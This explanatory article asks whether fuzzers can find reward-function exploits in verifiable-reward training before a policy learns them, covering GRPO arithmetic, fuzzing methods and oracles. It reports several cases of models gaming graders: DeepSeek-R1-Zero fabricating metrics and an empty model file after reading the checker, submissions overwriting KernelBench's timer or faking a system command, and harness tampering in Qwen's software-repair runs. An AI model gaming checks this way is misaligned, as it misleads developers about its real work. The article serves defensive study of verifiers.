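# Can fuzzing find reward exploits before a policy discovers them?

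## What is a reward exploit, and what is fuzzing?

A reward exploit is a repeatable way to get a high score from an automatic grader without doing the task the grader is supposed to measure. Reward exploits arise in reinforcement learning, where an AI model attempts a task many times, a reward function gives each attempt a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Fuzzing is a software testing method in which a program called a fuzzer generates large numbers of inputs, many of them odd or malformed, and runs another program on them to find failures. In 2026 researchers began fuzzing the reward functions of language models to find exploits before the models learn them during training.

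### A checker that reads the first number

For maths and coding tasks, the reward often comes from a program instead of a human judge. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models, named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The verifier is the program that checks an output and decides its reward. The policy is the model in training, which defines a probability distribution over possible outputs for any prompt. A rollout is one output that the training procedure samples from the policy and scores. On grade-school maths problems, the Tulu 3 verifier compared the last number in the output with the answer key and gave a reward of 10 for a match and 0 otherwise.

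Taking the last number is a reasonable rule. Taking the first one is a bug, and Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, includes it in a list of short, realistic verifier mistakes. Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 + 25?" and the checker accepts any output whose first number is 42. Write A(c) = 1 if the checker accepts output c, and T(c) = 1 if c is truly correct. Four outputs then cover the possibilities:

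| Output c | First number | A(c) | T(c) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer is 42." | 42 | 1 | 1 | correct acceptance |
| "42 looks too high, so the answer is 40." | 42 | 1 | 0 | false acceptance |
| "17 + 25 = 42" | 17 | 0 | 1 | false rejection |
| "The answer is 40." | 40 | 0 | 0 | correct rejection |

A false acceptance is any output with A(c) = 1 and T(c) = 0; most papers call it a false positive. A false rejection is any output with A(c) = 0 and T(c) = 1. Researchers usually report false acceptances as a share of all wrong outputs and false rejections as a share of all right ones. Both rates are necessary because a checker that rejects everything has no false acceptances but is useless.

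Rule-based maths checkers err more often by rejecting correct answers than by accepting wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, reports that these checkers have a precision of at least 0.99 on mathematics, meaning that almost every answer they accept is correct, but they recognise only 86 to 93 percent of correct answers. Test suites for code tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong programs.

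The arithmetic of training shows why a false acceptance matters. A common RLVR algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and compares each reward with the rest of the group. The result is the rollout's advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (The advantage A_i is different from the acceptance A(c) above.) A positive advantage makes a rollout more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If the checker accepts two of eight rollouts on the sum above, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If the accepted two are "The answer is 42." and "42 looks too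 high, so the answer is 40.", both get the same positive advantage, while a rejected rollout with the correct working "17 + 25 = 42" gets a negative one.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) point out in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that RLVR maximises the probability that the verifier accepts an output, averaged over prompts. This quantity doesn't distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones that the verifier accepts, so acceptance can rise while correctness falls.

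A single false acceptance is not yet an exploit. Gupta and Joshi, following earlier work, distinguish random errors, which are unrelated to the output's content, from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the output, such as a keyword or a format. A policy can learn to trigger a systematic error if it produces the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. The first-number bug is systematic, but it is less clear whether a policy would ever drift towards "42 looks too high". A policy that can open with 42 has usually done the sum already, and the honest answer earns the same reward.

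### Weak checks and interference with grading

The checker in the example so far runs exactly as its programmer wrote it, but it checks too little. We will call this a weak check. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), a set of tasks for models that can run commands and edit files, includes a coding example. In one task, the model must build a five-step machine-learning pipeline. The submission checker looks for three performance figures in a report and checks that a model file exists, but it never loads the model. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker's code, made up three plausible figures and saved an empty model file. The submission passed every automated check.

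Other exploits change the grading itself. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from KernelBench, a benchmark that asks for fast code to run on graphics processors. The verifier times the submitted code with a Python function that the submission can overwrite. A submission that makes this function always return zero gets credit for an infinite speedup, however slow the code is. In another example, a task requires a virtual display with three screen resolutions, which the verifier checks by running a standard system command. Some models replaced the command with a script that prints the three expected lines.

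Weak checks and interference call for different tests and repairs, and a low rate of one is no evidence about the rate of the other. If an answer checker only reads text, the output cannot tamper with it, so all of its exploits come from weak checks, and the repair is a better rule for reading or comparing answers. Interference is possible only where the output runs as code or issues commands that can reach the grader. A test for interference has to execute the output in that environment, and the repair is usually to isolate the grader. Zhong and colleagues suggest moving the timing into a separate process that the model cannot modify, or checking that the clock has not been altered.

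How often each occurs depends on the environment. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) ran an automated review of one of its models' attempts at software-repair tasks. The review flagged tailoring the solution to visible tests in 30 percent of attempts, tampering with the evaluation harness (the scripts that run the tests) in about 8 percent, and tampering with the expected test results in about 4 percent. These figures count suspicious behaviour whether or not it succeeded. The model passed the tests in 60 percent of attempts overall but in only 41 percent of those with harness tampering. The team had already closed several loopholes in these environments, which may be why attempts with tampering passed less often. The model may also have tampered mostly on tasks it could not solve.

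Some cheating does not meet the definition of false acceptance. In about 4 percent of the Qwen rollouts, the model retrieved an existing solution, such as the fix the project's developers had written. A copied fix may be correct, in which case T(c) = 1 and testing only the output will not reveal the cheating. The Qwen Team still counts this as reward hacking because its standard covers both the solution and how the model reached it. Published exploit rates can therefore differ solely because studies define exploits differently.

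### What a fuzzer does

The word "fuzz" comes from a 1988 class project at the University of Wisconsin, where Barton Miller chose it as the name for testing programs with random input. In the results he and his colleagues published in 1990, "fuzz" is a program that feeds random characters to other programs. Fuzzing still usually targets programs that may crash. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines fuzzing as running a program on inputs from outside the range it expects, since its developer is likely to have overlooked something there.

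Purely random input rarely gets past a program's first checks. The Fuzzing Book's *Mutation-Based Fuzzing* illustrates this with a program that accepts web addresses. If the fuzzer picks characters at random from a set of 96, the chance that the first seven spell "http://" is one in 96^7, or about one in 75 trillion. Almost every input fails the first check, so the code after it goes untested. Mutation-based fuzzing instead starts from a valid address, called the seed, and makes small random changes to it, called mutations, such as deleting or inserting a character. Many of the mutated addresses still pass the first check but are unusual enough to cause errors in later code.

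Coverage is the share of the target's code that the tests have executed. Many fuzzers use it to decide which inputs to keep. If a mutated input makes the program execute code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer saves that input and mutates it further. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) describes the loop that most modern fuzzers share. The fuzzer chooses an input from its collection, mutates it, runs the target on it, and keeps the new input if the run was interesting, for example because it reached new code. It repeats these steps until it reaches its goal or runs out of time.

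A fuzzer also needs an oracle, which is a way to tell when a test's outcome is wrong. Early fuzzers used crashes as the oracle. Later ones added subtler oracles. *SoK* (2024), a review of how researchers evaluate fuzzers, mentions sanitizers, which are extra checks that expose hidden memory errors, and differential testing, which compares two programs that should agree. Crashes have the great advantage of being unambiguous. OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software, has reported tens of thousands of bugs since 2016, and *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) puts its false-alarm rate near zero.

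Most of this machinery fits the first-number checker easily. The seed could be "The answer is 42." A mutation could add other text after the number or change the number at the end. After enough attempts, the fuzzer produces something like "42 looks too high, so the answer is 40." The checker runs normally and returns 1. Because nothing crashes, a crash oracle reports nothing. The fuzzer needs another way to judge whether the answer is right, which is much harder to obtain. Ray used a stricter checker and recorded the outputs that the buggy checker accepted and the stricter one rejected. Ray planted the bugs in synthetic tasks and did not train a language model. The experiments show that the method can work on simple verifiers, but not that it finds the exploits a policy would find.

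### Why it matters which search gets there first

If an engineer finds a flaw before training, they only have to repair it and perhaps run a few more tests. If the policy finds it, training has already rewarded the policy for exploiting it, probably many times. This happened when the developers of *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, used its verifier as a reward function. The verifier relied partly on a language model as judge, and the agent learned to fill its answers with strings that looked like increasingly complex code, which the judge accepted. The developers discovered the flaw only after it had spoiled a training run. They added a simple check on the style of answers, and the exploit stopped in follow-up experiments.

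The training record may not reveal the problem either. Moya and colleagues prove that, in their model of RLVR, the complete record of prompts, outputs and verifier decisions has the same distribution whether or not some accepted outputs are wrong. A monitor that sees only this record can't tell the two cases apart without outside information about correctness. The verifier's overall error rate is also a poor warning. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports experiments in which systematic errors were deliberately added to a verifier. The policy sometimes learned more slowly, sometimes stalled and sometimes collapsed, and the error rate did not predict which.

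Correcting the verifier late also does not undo what the policy has already learned. Gupta and Joshi report that using a faultless verifier on every second training step prevented the collapse, but the policy kept producing the text that triggered the error.

Some verifier flaws would do little harm if nobody found them. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two rival accounts of how false acceptances affect training. In one, RLVR is robust to these errors, and any hacking is inherited from the model that training started with. In the other, training actively amplifies hacking. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which incomplete tests inflated the training reward, but accuracy on held-out tests stayed the same and the share of false acceptances did not grow over 800 steps. However, it is hard to tell in advance which flaws are harmless, and a developer must decide whether to trust a verifier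 before spending computing time on training. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) argues that people who assemble coding tasks need to know beforehand what fraction of those tasks reward an incorrect solution.

Whether fuzzing can supply that knowledge depends on three questions. The first is whether a fuzzer or a training policy finds more false acceptances with the same search budget (the same number of verifier queries, attempts or hours), and whether they find the same ones. The second is whether coverage carries over to reward functions. It may not, because a handful of ordinary answers can execute every line of the first-number checker without revealing the bug. The third is what a developer can mean by calling a verifier "hardened". Zhong and colleagues use the word for patching a verifier to eliminate exploits, and they keep a patch only if a legitimate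 solution still passes. The Qwen Team doubts that any fixed reward function can stay effective as the policy grows more capable. If that is right, developers who call a verifier "hardened" would always need to specify the attacker and its search budget.

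## How do a fuzzer and a training policy search for accepted inputs?

A fuzzer and a policy in training both search by repeatedly proposing an output, running the verifier on it and using the result to shape the next proposals. They differ mainly in which outputs they build on. A coverage-guided fuzzer builds on any input that makes the verifier execute new code, even if the verifier rejects it, while a policy builds on outputs that score higher than its other attempts at the same task.

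### The coverage-guided loop

Suppose a maths checker has the answer key 42 for "What is 17 + 25?" and works in four steps:

1. If the output lacks the words "Final answer:", return 0.
2. Read the text after those words as a number. If that fails, return 0.
3. If a percent sign follows the number, return 1 when the number is within 5 of the key and 0 otherwise.
4. If there is no percent sign, return 1 when the number equals the key and 0 otherwise.

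The bug is in step 3, where the programmer allowed too much room for rounding. As a result, "Final answer: 40%" earns the full reward.

Before the search starts, a tool adds instrumentation to the checker: small pieces of code that record which branches each run takes. (A branch is one of the paths the code can take at a decision, such as whether the marker words are present.) In American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a fuzzer that many later ones copy or extend, the instrumentation also records roughly how often the run took each branch (Paaßen, Surminski and colleagues, 2021, *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!*).

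AFL starts each round by selecting a seed to mutate. For every branch, it records the smallest and fastest input that reaches that branch, and it selects these inputs more often. It also sets how many mutated copies of the seed to make, a number called the seed's energy. In this example the only seed is "The answer is 40", which fails at step 1.

The fuzzer then mutates the seed. AFL first makes systematic changes, such as flipping single bits or inserting extreme values, and then applies several random changes in a row. Some fuzzers also insert strings from a dictionary. If the dictionary contains "Final answer:", the fuzzer will eventually try "Final answer: The answer is 40".

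Next, the fuzzer runs the instrumented checker on the mutated input. The checker still returns 0, but the run gets past step 1 and fails at step 2. No earlier input had taken that branch, so the fuzzer saves this one as a new seed. In a later round it deletes three words and gets "Final answer: 40", which still scores 0 but reaches step 4, so the fuzzer saves it too. Eventually it adds a percent sign, and "Final answer: 40%" takes the faulty branch and scores 1.

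After each run, the fuzzer uses the coverage record to decide whether to save the input and the oracle to decide whether to report a fault. It saved the two intermediate inputs because they reached new code, although neither revealed a fault. If the fuzzer later tries "Final answer: 41%", the result is another false acceptance, but the input reaches no new code, so the fuzzer doesn't save it as a seed. To report the fault in this example, the oracle needs a way to identify 40% as a wrong answer, and the coverage record doesn't contain that information.

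Fuzzers differ in when they end the loop. Klees and colleagues note that libFuzzer stops at the first crash by default, while AFL continues and looks for different crashes.

Coverage only helps if partial progress reaches a new branch. Manès and colleagues give the example of a program that tests whether a 32-bit number equals 42. A random guess succeeds about once in 2^32 tries, or about 4 billion, and a nearly correct guess takes the same branch as a completely wrong one. Some fuzzers therefore rewrite the comparison as four smaller ones, each checking a single byte. A fuzzer that guesses one byte at a time and saves each success then needs about 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses on average.

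### Fuzzers without instrumentation, and better ways to write inputs

AFL is a grey-box fuzzer because it gets some information about what happens inside the target. A black-box fuzzer gets only the target's input and output, and a verifier's output is the score. Starting from "The answer is 40", a black-box fuzzer would have to insert the marker, delete the extra words and add the percent sign with no sign that it was getting closer. It does much better starting from an accepted output such as "Final answer: 42", which is only two small changes away from "Final answer: 40%".

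A black-box fuzzer can still learn from its results. Manès and colleagues describe one that ran more tests with the settings that had produced the most bugs per run. Over 5 million runs of the video program ffmpeg, it found 85 percent more distinct crashes than when it chose settings uniformly at random. Later researchers treated the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player divides a limited number of tries among options with unknown payoffs. Their version found 1.5 times as many distinct bugs as the existing fuzzer in the same time.

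At the other extreme, white-box fuzzers analyse the program's code. Most use symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown, collects the conditions along a path through the program and uses a solver to find an input that satisfies them. For the checker above, symbolic execution could determine directly that step 3 accepts any number from 37 to 47 followed by a percent sign. But the method is slow because it has to analyse every instruction the program executes.

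Fuzzers also differ in how they create inputs. Some mutate seeds, while generation-based fuzzers build each input from a description of the format. The description may be a template with blanks to fill in or a grammar, which lets a browser fuzzer generate random but valid JavaScript. Some fuzzers learn the format by training a neural network on sample files.

Ray's verifier fuzzer uses templates. For maths, these include answers that contradict themselves and wrong reasoning followed by a correct final answer. For tool calls, they include requests that give the same field twice. Templates transfer easily between tasks. For example, "[key] looks too high, so the answer is [another number]" works on any sum, while "42 looks too high, so the answer is 40" is only useful when the key is 42.

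A language model can replace the templates and write candidate outputs for each task. The search is still a kind of fuzzing, with an unusually capable input generator, until the verifier's scores are used to update the model's weights. At that point, the model is a policy in training.

Ray's experiments include a simple fuzzer and a simple policy. The fuzzer samples templates, keeps those that earn high rewards and mutates them. The policy has one adjustable number per template, and training raises the numbers for templates that earn rewards. Both use the same pool of templates and receive only the reward as feedback. This setup makes the update rules easy to study, but unlike a language model, the small policy can't write anything outside the pool.

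### How GRPO turns scores into a search

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, gives the steps for one task. The training procedure samples G outputs from the current policy and computes the advantage A_i of each, which is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the standard deviation. It then assigns this advantage to every token of the output (a token is a word or piece of a word) and changes the model's weights:

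change in weights ∝ (1/G) × Σ A_i × ∇ log π(o_i)

Here π(o_i) is the probability the policy assigns to output o_i, and ∇ log π(o_i) is the direction of weight change that raises that probability fastest. The update moves the weights in this direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. Most implementations also limit how much one update can change the policy.

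Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a task it cannot solve. Seven are honest attempts that fail and score 0. The eighth happens to exploit the verifier and scores 1. The group mean is 0.125, so before scaling, the exploit gets 1 − 0.125 = 0.875 and each failure gets 0 − 0.125 = −0.125. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.33, gives +2.65 for the exploit and −0.38 for each failure. The update therefore makes the exploit more likely and the seven honest attempts less likely.

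The size of the advantage depends on how many of the eight outputs the verifier accepts:

| Accepted outputs | Accepted: before scaling | Accepted: after scaling | Rejected: before scaling | Rejected: after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.875 | +2.65 | −0.125 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +0.5 | +1.00 | −0.5 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.125 | +0.38 | −0.875 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

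In the top and bottom rows, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. This is common in practice. If the verifier accepts each attempt with probability a, all G attempts get the same reward with probability a^G + (1 − a)^G. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied this formula to about 216,000 maths problems with known solve rates and found that the policy would learn nothing from 44 percent of groups of eight.

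On a task that the policy never solves, only groups containing an exploit therefore change the policy. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, strengthens this effect by discarding groups with equal rewards and sampling more to replace them. The only groups it keeps from such a task are those in which the verifier wrongly accepted an output.

An exploit gets a smaller advantage when its group also contains correct answers. Suppose a group contains four correct answers, one exploit and three failures. The mean reward is 0.625, and the correct answers and the exploit all get the same advantage, +0.375 before scaling and +0.77 after. The update therefore favors the exploit over the failures but not over the correct answers. The scaled advantage is less than a third of the 2.65 that the exploit gets when it is the only success.

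Correct answers also appear far more often than a rare exploit, so they receive most of the reinforcement. For a policy with one adjustable number per output, like Ray's, the average push on output a from an unscaled policy-gradient update is:

π(a) × (R(a) − R̄)

R(a) is the reward of the output and R̄ is the policy's average reward on the task. If the policy answers correctly half the time and produces the exploit once in 10,000 attempts, the push is about 0.25 for the correct answer and 0.00005 for the exploit, so the correct answer gets 5,000 times as much. If the policy can't solve the task, the push on the exploit is still only about 0.0001, but no other output is pushed up.

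Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested how problem difficulty affects a small language model trained against language-model judges. The judges accepted certain worthless answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model to produce such strings more often, then trained it either on hard problems, which it had solved once or twice in eight attempts, or on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times.

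A string counted as exploited when its share of wrongly accepted outputs rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. Exploitation occurred only on the hard problems in 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, and never on the easy ones. Where the judges were vulnerable, an accepted exploit received an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. The gap is in the direction expected from the arithmetic, but difficulty may not explain all of it because the two sets of problems came partly from different sources.

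Part of the effect comes from dividing by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview, explains that this step gives extra weight to very easy and very hard tasks, where the standard deviation is small. Without the division, as in the variant Dr. GRPO, the lone exploit gets an advantage of 0.875, compared with 0.375 when it shares the group with four correct answers. The ratio between the two falls from about 3.4 to 2.3, so Dr. GRPO weakens the preference for exploits on hard tasks but does not remove it.

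An exploit that the judge accepts only some of the time can also fail to become more common during training, because its average advantage is positive only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other outputs. In one of Lyu and colleagues' runs, the judge accepted a fake system message on 30 percent of problems and the policy's ordinary outputs about 26 percent of the time. The message had almost no advantage, and its share of the policy's outputs stayed flat.

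### How long discovery takes

Training can't reinforce an exploit that the policy never produces. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this with a small table-based policy trained with GRPO. Training makes traits that accompany reward more common, but it can't change how often a trait appears if none of the possible outputs displays it. A language model rarely gives any output a probability of exactly zero, so the practical question is how long a rare exploit takes to appear.

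If each rollout has probability p of being the exploit, then all of n independent rollouts miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing it at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each rollout has a probability p = 1 in 10,000 of finding an exploit and each training step uses 1,000 rollouts, the chance that the policy has found the exploit is about 10 percent after one step, 63 percent after ten and 95 percent after thirty. As a rule of thumb, a 95 percent chance takes about 3/p rollouts. An exploit with p = 1 in a million would therefore take about 3,000 steps at the same rate, and many training runs end before that.

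If the verifier accepts the exploit only some of the time, p is the probability that the policy produces it and the verifier accepts it. If the policy tries an exploit once in 10,000 attempts and the verifier accepts it a third of the time, training needs about 90 steps for a 95 percent chance of a first reward.

The formula also assumes that the exploit is spread evenly over tasks, although some exploits depend heavily on the prompt. In an extreme case, the policy might always produce the exploit on one task in 10,000 and never on the others. With groups of eight, 30,000 rollouts cover 3,750 randomly chosen tasks, so the chance of including that task is about 31 percent. Even if it were included, all eight outputs would earn the same reward, and the policy would learn nothing from them.

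The value of 1 in 10,000 is realistic for at least one model. Lyu and colleagues sampled 174,760 answers from their model before any fine-tuning and found 19 that matched one of 14 known exploit patterns.

But a policy that produces an exploit once may still be far from adopting it. When Lyu and colleagues trained the same model without the special fine-tuning, it produced 5 such answers in 76,800 rollouts, and exploitation never set in. In the main fine-tuned runs where exploitation set in, the pattern had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times by then. With p = 1 in 10,000 and 1,000 rollouts per step, a pattern that is always accepted is rewarded once every ten steps on average. If p never changed, 234 rewards would take 2,340 steps. Each reward should raise p somewhat, so the real time would be shorter, but it could still be much longer than the 30 steps it takes to see the exploit once.

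These figures come from one model with 1.5 billion parameters and one family of tasks, and the number of rewards needed probably varies a great deal between settings. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied 325 training runs on coding problems with deliberate loopholes and found that policies that exploited the loophole more often at the start did not always reach heavy exploitation sooner. The order of the tasks, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per task all changed the timing.

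More rollouts per task led to earlier exploitation, as the discovery formula would suggest. With p = 1 in 10,000, the exploit appears in about 0.16 percent of groups of 16 rollouts and about 0.64 percent of groups of 64. Training on easy tasks first also led to earlier exploitation than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard tasks then come last, when there are few correct answers to compete with the exploits.

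A policy can write some falsely accepted programs without searching for them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 programming tasks whose original tests accept some faulty programs. The models were already writing such programs in the first training steps, but the share of these programs did not grow over 400 steps. They were mostly ordinary mistakes that the tests missed, and they differed from task to task, so there was no single trick for training to reinforce.

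### The two searches compared

The discovery formula also applies to fuzzers, with p as the chance that one generated input is an exploit. A coverage-guided fuzzer can raise p before it finds any exploit, because it saves inputs that get part of the way to one, while a policy has to earn some reward first. The table compares both with black-box fuzzers, which have neither coverage feedback nor trainable weights.

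| | Coverage-guided fuzzer | Black-box fuzzer | Policy trained with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of proposals | Mutations of saved inputs | Mutations, grammars, templates or a fixed language model | The model's own distribution over outputs |
| Feedback | Branches executed, plus the oracle's verdict | The score and the oracle's verdict | The score relative to the rest of the group |
| Memory | A collection of inputs that reached new code | None, or a record of which seeds or templates succeeded | The model's weights |
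| Cost per query | Mostly running the verifier | Running the verifier, plus the language model if there is one | Generating the output, running the verifier and updating the weights |
| Verifier's code | Needed for instrumentation | Not needed | Not needed |

The last row has an exception. A policy that can run commands may find and read the verifier's code, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did in Thaman's pipeline task. Its search can then use the source code, although GRPO itself still uses only the score.

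A fuzzer can use far less compute per input than a training policy. Deng and colleagues' runs produced more than 19.3 million rollouts in about 9,000 hours of GPU time, or roughly 1.7 seconds per rollout. Lyu and colleagues' main runs each produced 76,800 rollouts in 4.8 hours on average, or about 0.2 seconds per rollout. A fuzzer that only edits text needs no GPU to produce its inputs. Ray ran all the fuzzing experiments in ordinary Python on a local machine, and Paaßen and colleagues note that a typical fuzzer executes millions of tests.

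This gap shrinks when the verifier is expensive to run. If each check involves a large judge model or several minutes of software tests, verification makes up most of the cost of either search, and the fuzzer's cheaper proposals save little. Because those proposals still cost less than the policy's, giving both searches the same number of verifier queries favours the policy more than giving them the same amount of money.

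Coverage is most valuable where the reward is flat. In the percent-sign example, the first three inputs all scored 0. A policy that produced only such outputs would learn nothing, because the rewards within every group would be equal. But the three inputs failed at different steps (1, 2 and 4), and the fuzzer used those differences to reach the bug. The branches of real verifiers may not mark useful progress so clearly.

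Many exploits are long and have to be valid in every detail, and a policy is more likely than a fuzzer to propose such inputs. To fool the KernelBench timer, for example, a submission has to be a working Python program that replaces the right function. Random edits usually break a program, and a template only helps if somebody has already thought of the trick. A language model has seen a lot of code and can write such a replacement in one attempt. For this exploit, p might be one in many billions for a mutation fuzzer and one in several thousand for a policy. These numbers are only illustrative, but a gap of that size would outweigh any difference in speed.

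A policy also carries what it learns from one task to the next. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to their training runs to estimate how much rewarding an exploit on one task raises exploitation on the others. On the task with the strongest estimated effect, the model had written a program that returned the right answers for three example inputs and 0 for everything else. The same trick works on any task with weak tests, and a policy rewarded for it on one problem can become more likely to try it on the rest. A fuzzer's saved program would be useless on a different problem unless someone turned it into a template.

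The way a policy retains past successes also narrows its search. It produces a successful exploit more and more often, while a coverage-guided fuzzer moves on once an exploit stops reaching new code. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the successful pattern crowded out the others, and each run with exploitation revealed only one or two of the 14 patterns. When the researchers blocked that pattern in two of these runs and repeated the training, a different one became dominant, 10 to 20 steps later than the original had. A developer who relies on training runs to find exploits may therefore have to patch the verifier and retrain several times to uncover flaws that a fuzzer could report in a single search.

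## How can a fuzzer tell that an accepted answer is wrong?

A false acceptance doesn't crash the verifier, so the fuzzer needs another way to tell that the output is wrong. Software testers call this the oracle problem.

Detecting wrong answers is unusually hard when the fuzzer's target is a verifier, because the oracle and the verifier must both distinguish right outputs from wrong ones. If a developer had a fast program that always did this, they would use it as the verifier. The oracle therefore needs some advantage that the verifier lacks. For example, it can use a check that is too slow to run on millions of rollouts, or one that works only on outputs that the fuzzer built itself.

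O(c) is 1 if the oracle accepts output c as correct and 0 if it rejects it. The fuzzer reports an exploit when A(c) = 1 and O(c) = 0, meaning that the verifier accepts the output but the oracle rejects it. If the output is actually correct, the report is a false alarm. If the output is wrong but O(c) = 1, the fuzzer doesn't report it, however often the search produces it.

### Outputs with a known label

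The easiest oracle to build changes a right answer into a wrong one. If the key is 42, then 43 is wrong and nobody has to judge it. A fuzzer can also make a change that keeps a right answer right, such as adding a full stop, and if the verifier rejects the new version, the verifier has made an error. Testers call this approach metamorphic testing, which checks how a program responds to a change whose effect the tester already knows.

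Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, applied 43 such changes to 4,990 maths answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four verifiers. The verifiers accepted between 54 and 95 percent of the rewrites that kept the meaning. Three of them rejected every answer that was off by one. The fourth rejected all of these when the key was below 10,000 and accepted all of them from 10,000 up. It accepts a number when

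|answer − key| / |key| ≤ 0.0001

If an answer is off by one, the left side is 1/key, which falls to 0.0001 when the key reaches 10,000. A fuzzer that tried only small sums such as 17 + 25 would not have found this bug.

The method also works for outputs other than short answers. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* corrupted the reference outputs of 40 scientific tasks, for example by scaling the numbers or shuffling the rows. Five of the 40 graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. One of the five checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table.

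*Gaia2* similarly tests its verifier by altering correct sequences of agent actions. It warns that such tests catch only the behaviours somebody anticipated, and that the altered sequences may not resemble what a real agent would do.

Sometimes the label is wrong. Changing 42 to 42.0 leaves the number the same, and an edit to a program may not change what the program computes. Labels are even less reliable when a language model supplies the supposedly wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that collected such answers from a model to use as deliberately false labels, and 16.4 percent of them were correct. In the code audit, an attacker model had to write incorrect patches (changes to a program's code) that would pass the tests. When it could not see the correct patch, 28 of its 91 passing patches were the correct one.

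### Comparison with a second check

For differential testing, the fuzzer needs a second check to compare with the verifier's verdict. Ray used stricter verifiers for this, but for code the fuzzer can compare the accepted answer with the developers' own solution.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) applies this method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. A model has to write a patch for each issue, and the benchmark runs some of the project's tests on it. The researchers had a language model write new tests that would pass with either the developers' patch or the patch being checked, but not both. Of the patches that had passed the benchmark, 29.6 percent behaved differently from the developers' patch. The researchers inspected 77 of these by hand and found that only 22 were certainly wrong. A difference is therefore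 weak evidence of an error, because an issue often has several acceptable solutions.

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces these false alarms by starting from the task description. An AI agent lists the requirements in the description, looks for ones that a patch may violate and writes tests for them. It keeps a test only if the developers' solution passes. A second agent then checks that the description asks for the tested behaviour. In one task, a patch had to produce compressed data smaller than a baseline. The patch cut the data off one byte short of the baseline's length, which made it unreadable. The official tests accepted the patch because they compared only the lengths, but a test that decompresses the data rejects it.

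Yao and colleagues rejected 1,545 (34.4 percent) of 4,487 patches and other solutions that had passed their benchmarks' checks. Running each new test on the developers' solution is an important safeguard, since 61.9 percent of the model-written tests in the code audit failed on the correct patch. But this safeguard assumes that the developers' solution is right. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11 percent of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a popular set of programming tasks. If the reference solution contains the same mistake as the output, it fails the test that would expose the mistake, and the agent discards that test.

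A simpler option is to hide some of the existing tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) held back 30 percent of the tests, up to ten per problem, for 154 hard programming problems. Across three coding agents, 14 submissions passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Seven of these were reward hacks and three were heuristics, shortcuts that give the right output for many inputs but don't solve the general problem. The other four were honest attempts with a slow algorithm or a missed edge case, so a count of hidden-test failures would overstate cheating. In three further cases, a heuristic also passed the hidden tests, which came from the same suite as the visible ones and had the same gaps.

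### Renaming the task

A different kind of metamorphic test changes the task and leaves the output alone. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses it on logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains, including which ones go east, and the model has to write a logical rule that explains the pattern. The checker applies the rule to the listed trains and compares the results with the correct directions.

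Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. "A train goes east if it has a red car" and "train0 goes east" both pass the check, but the second lists the answer without giving a rule.

Helff and colleagues separate general rules from shortcuts by giving every train and car a new name and keeping properties such as colour unchanged. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but "train0 goes east" fails because no train has that name any more. An output counts as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle and fails on the renamed one. The test needs no reference rule and no access to the model's weights or reasoning.

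They tested each model on 1,000 puzzles, 250 of them in the hardest tier. These are some of the results:

| Model | Hard puzzles solved after renaming | Shortcuts, 250 hard puzzles | Shortcuts, all 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
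| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 |

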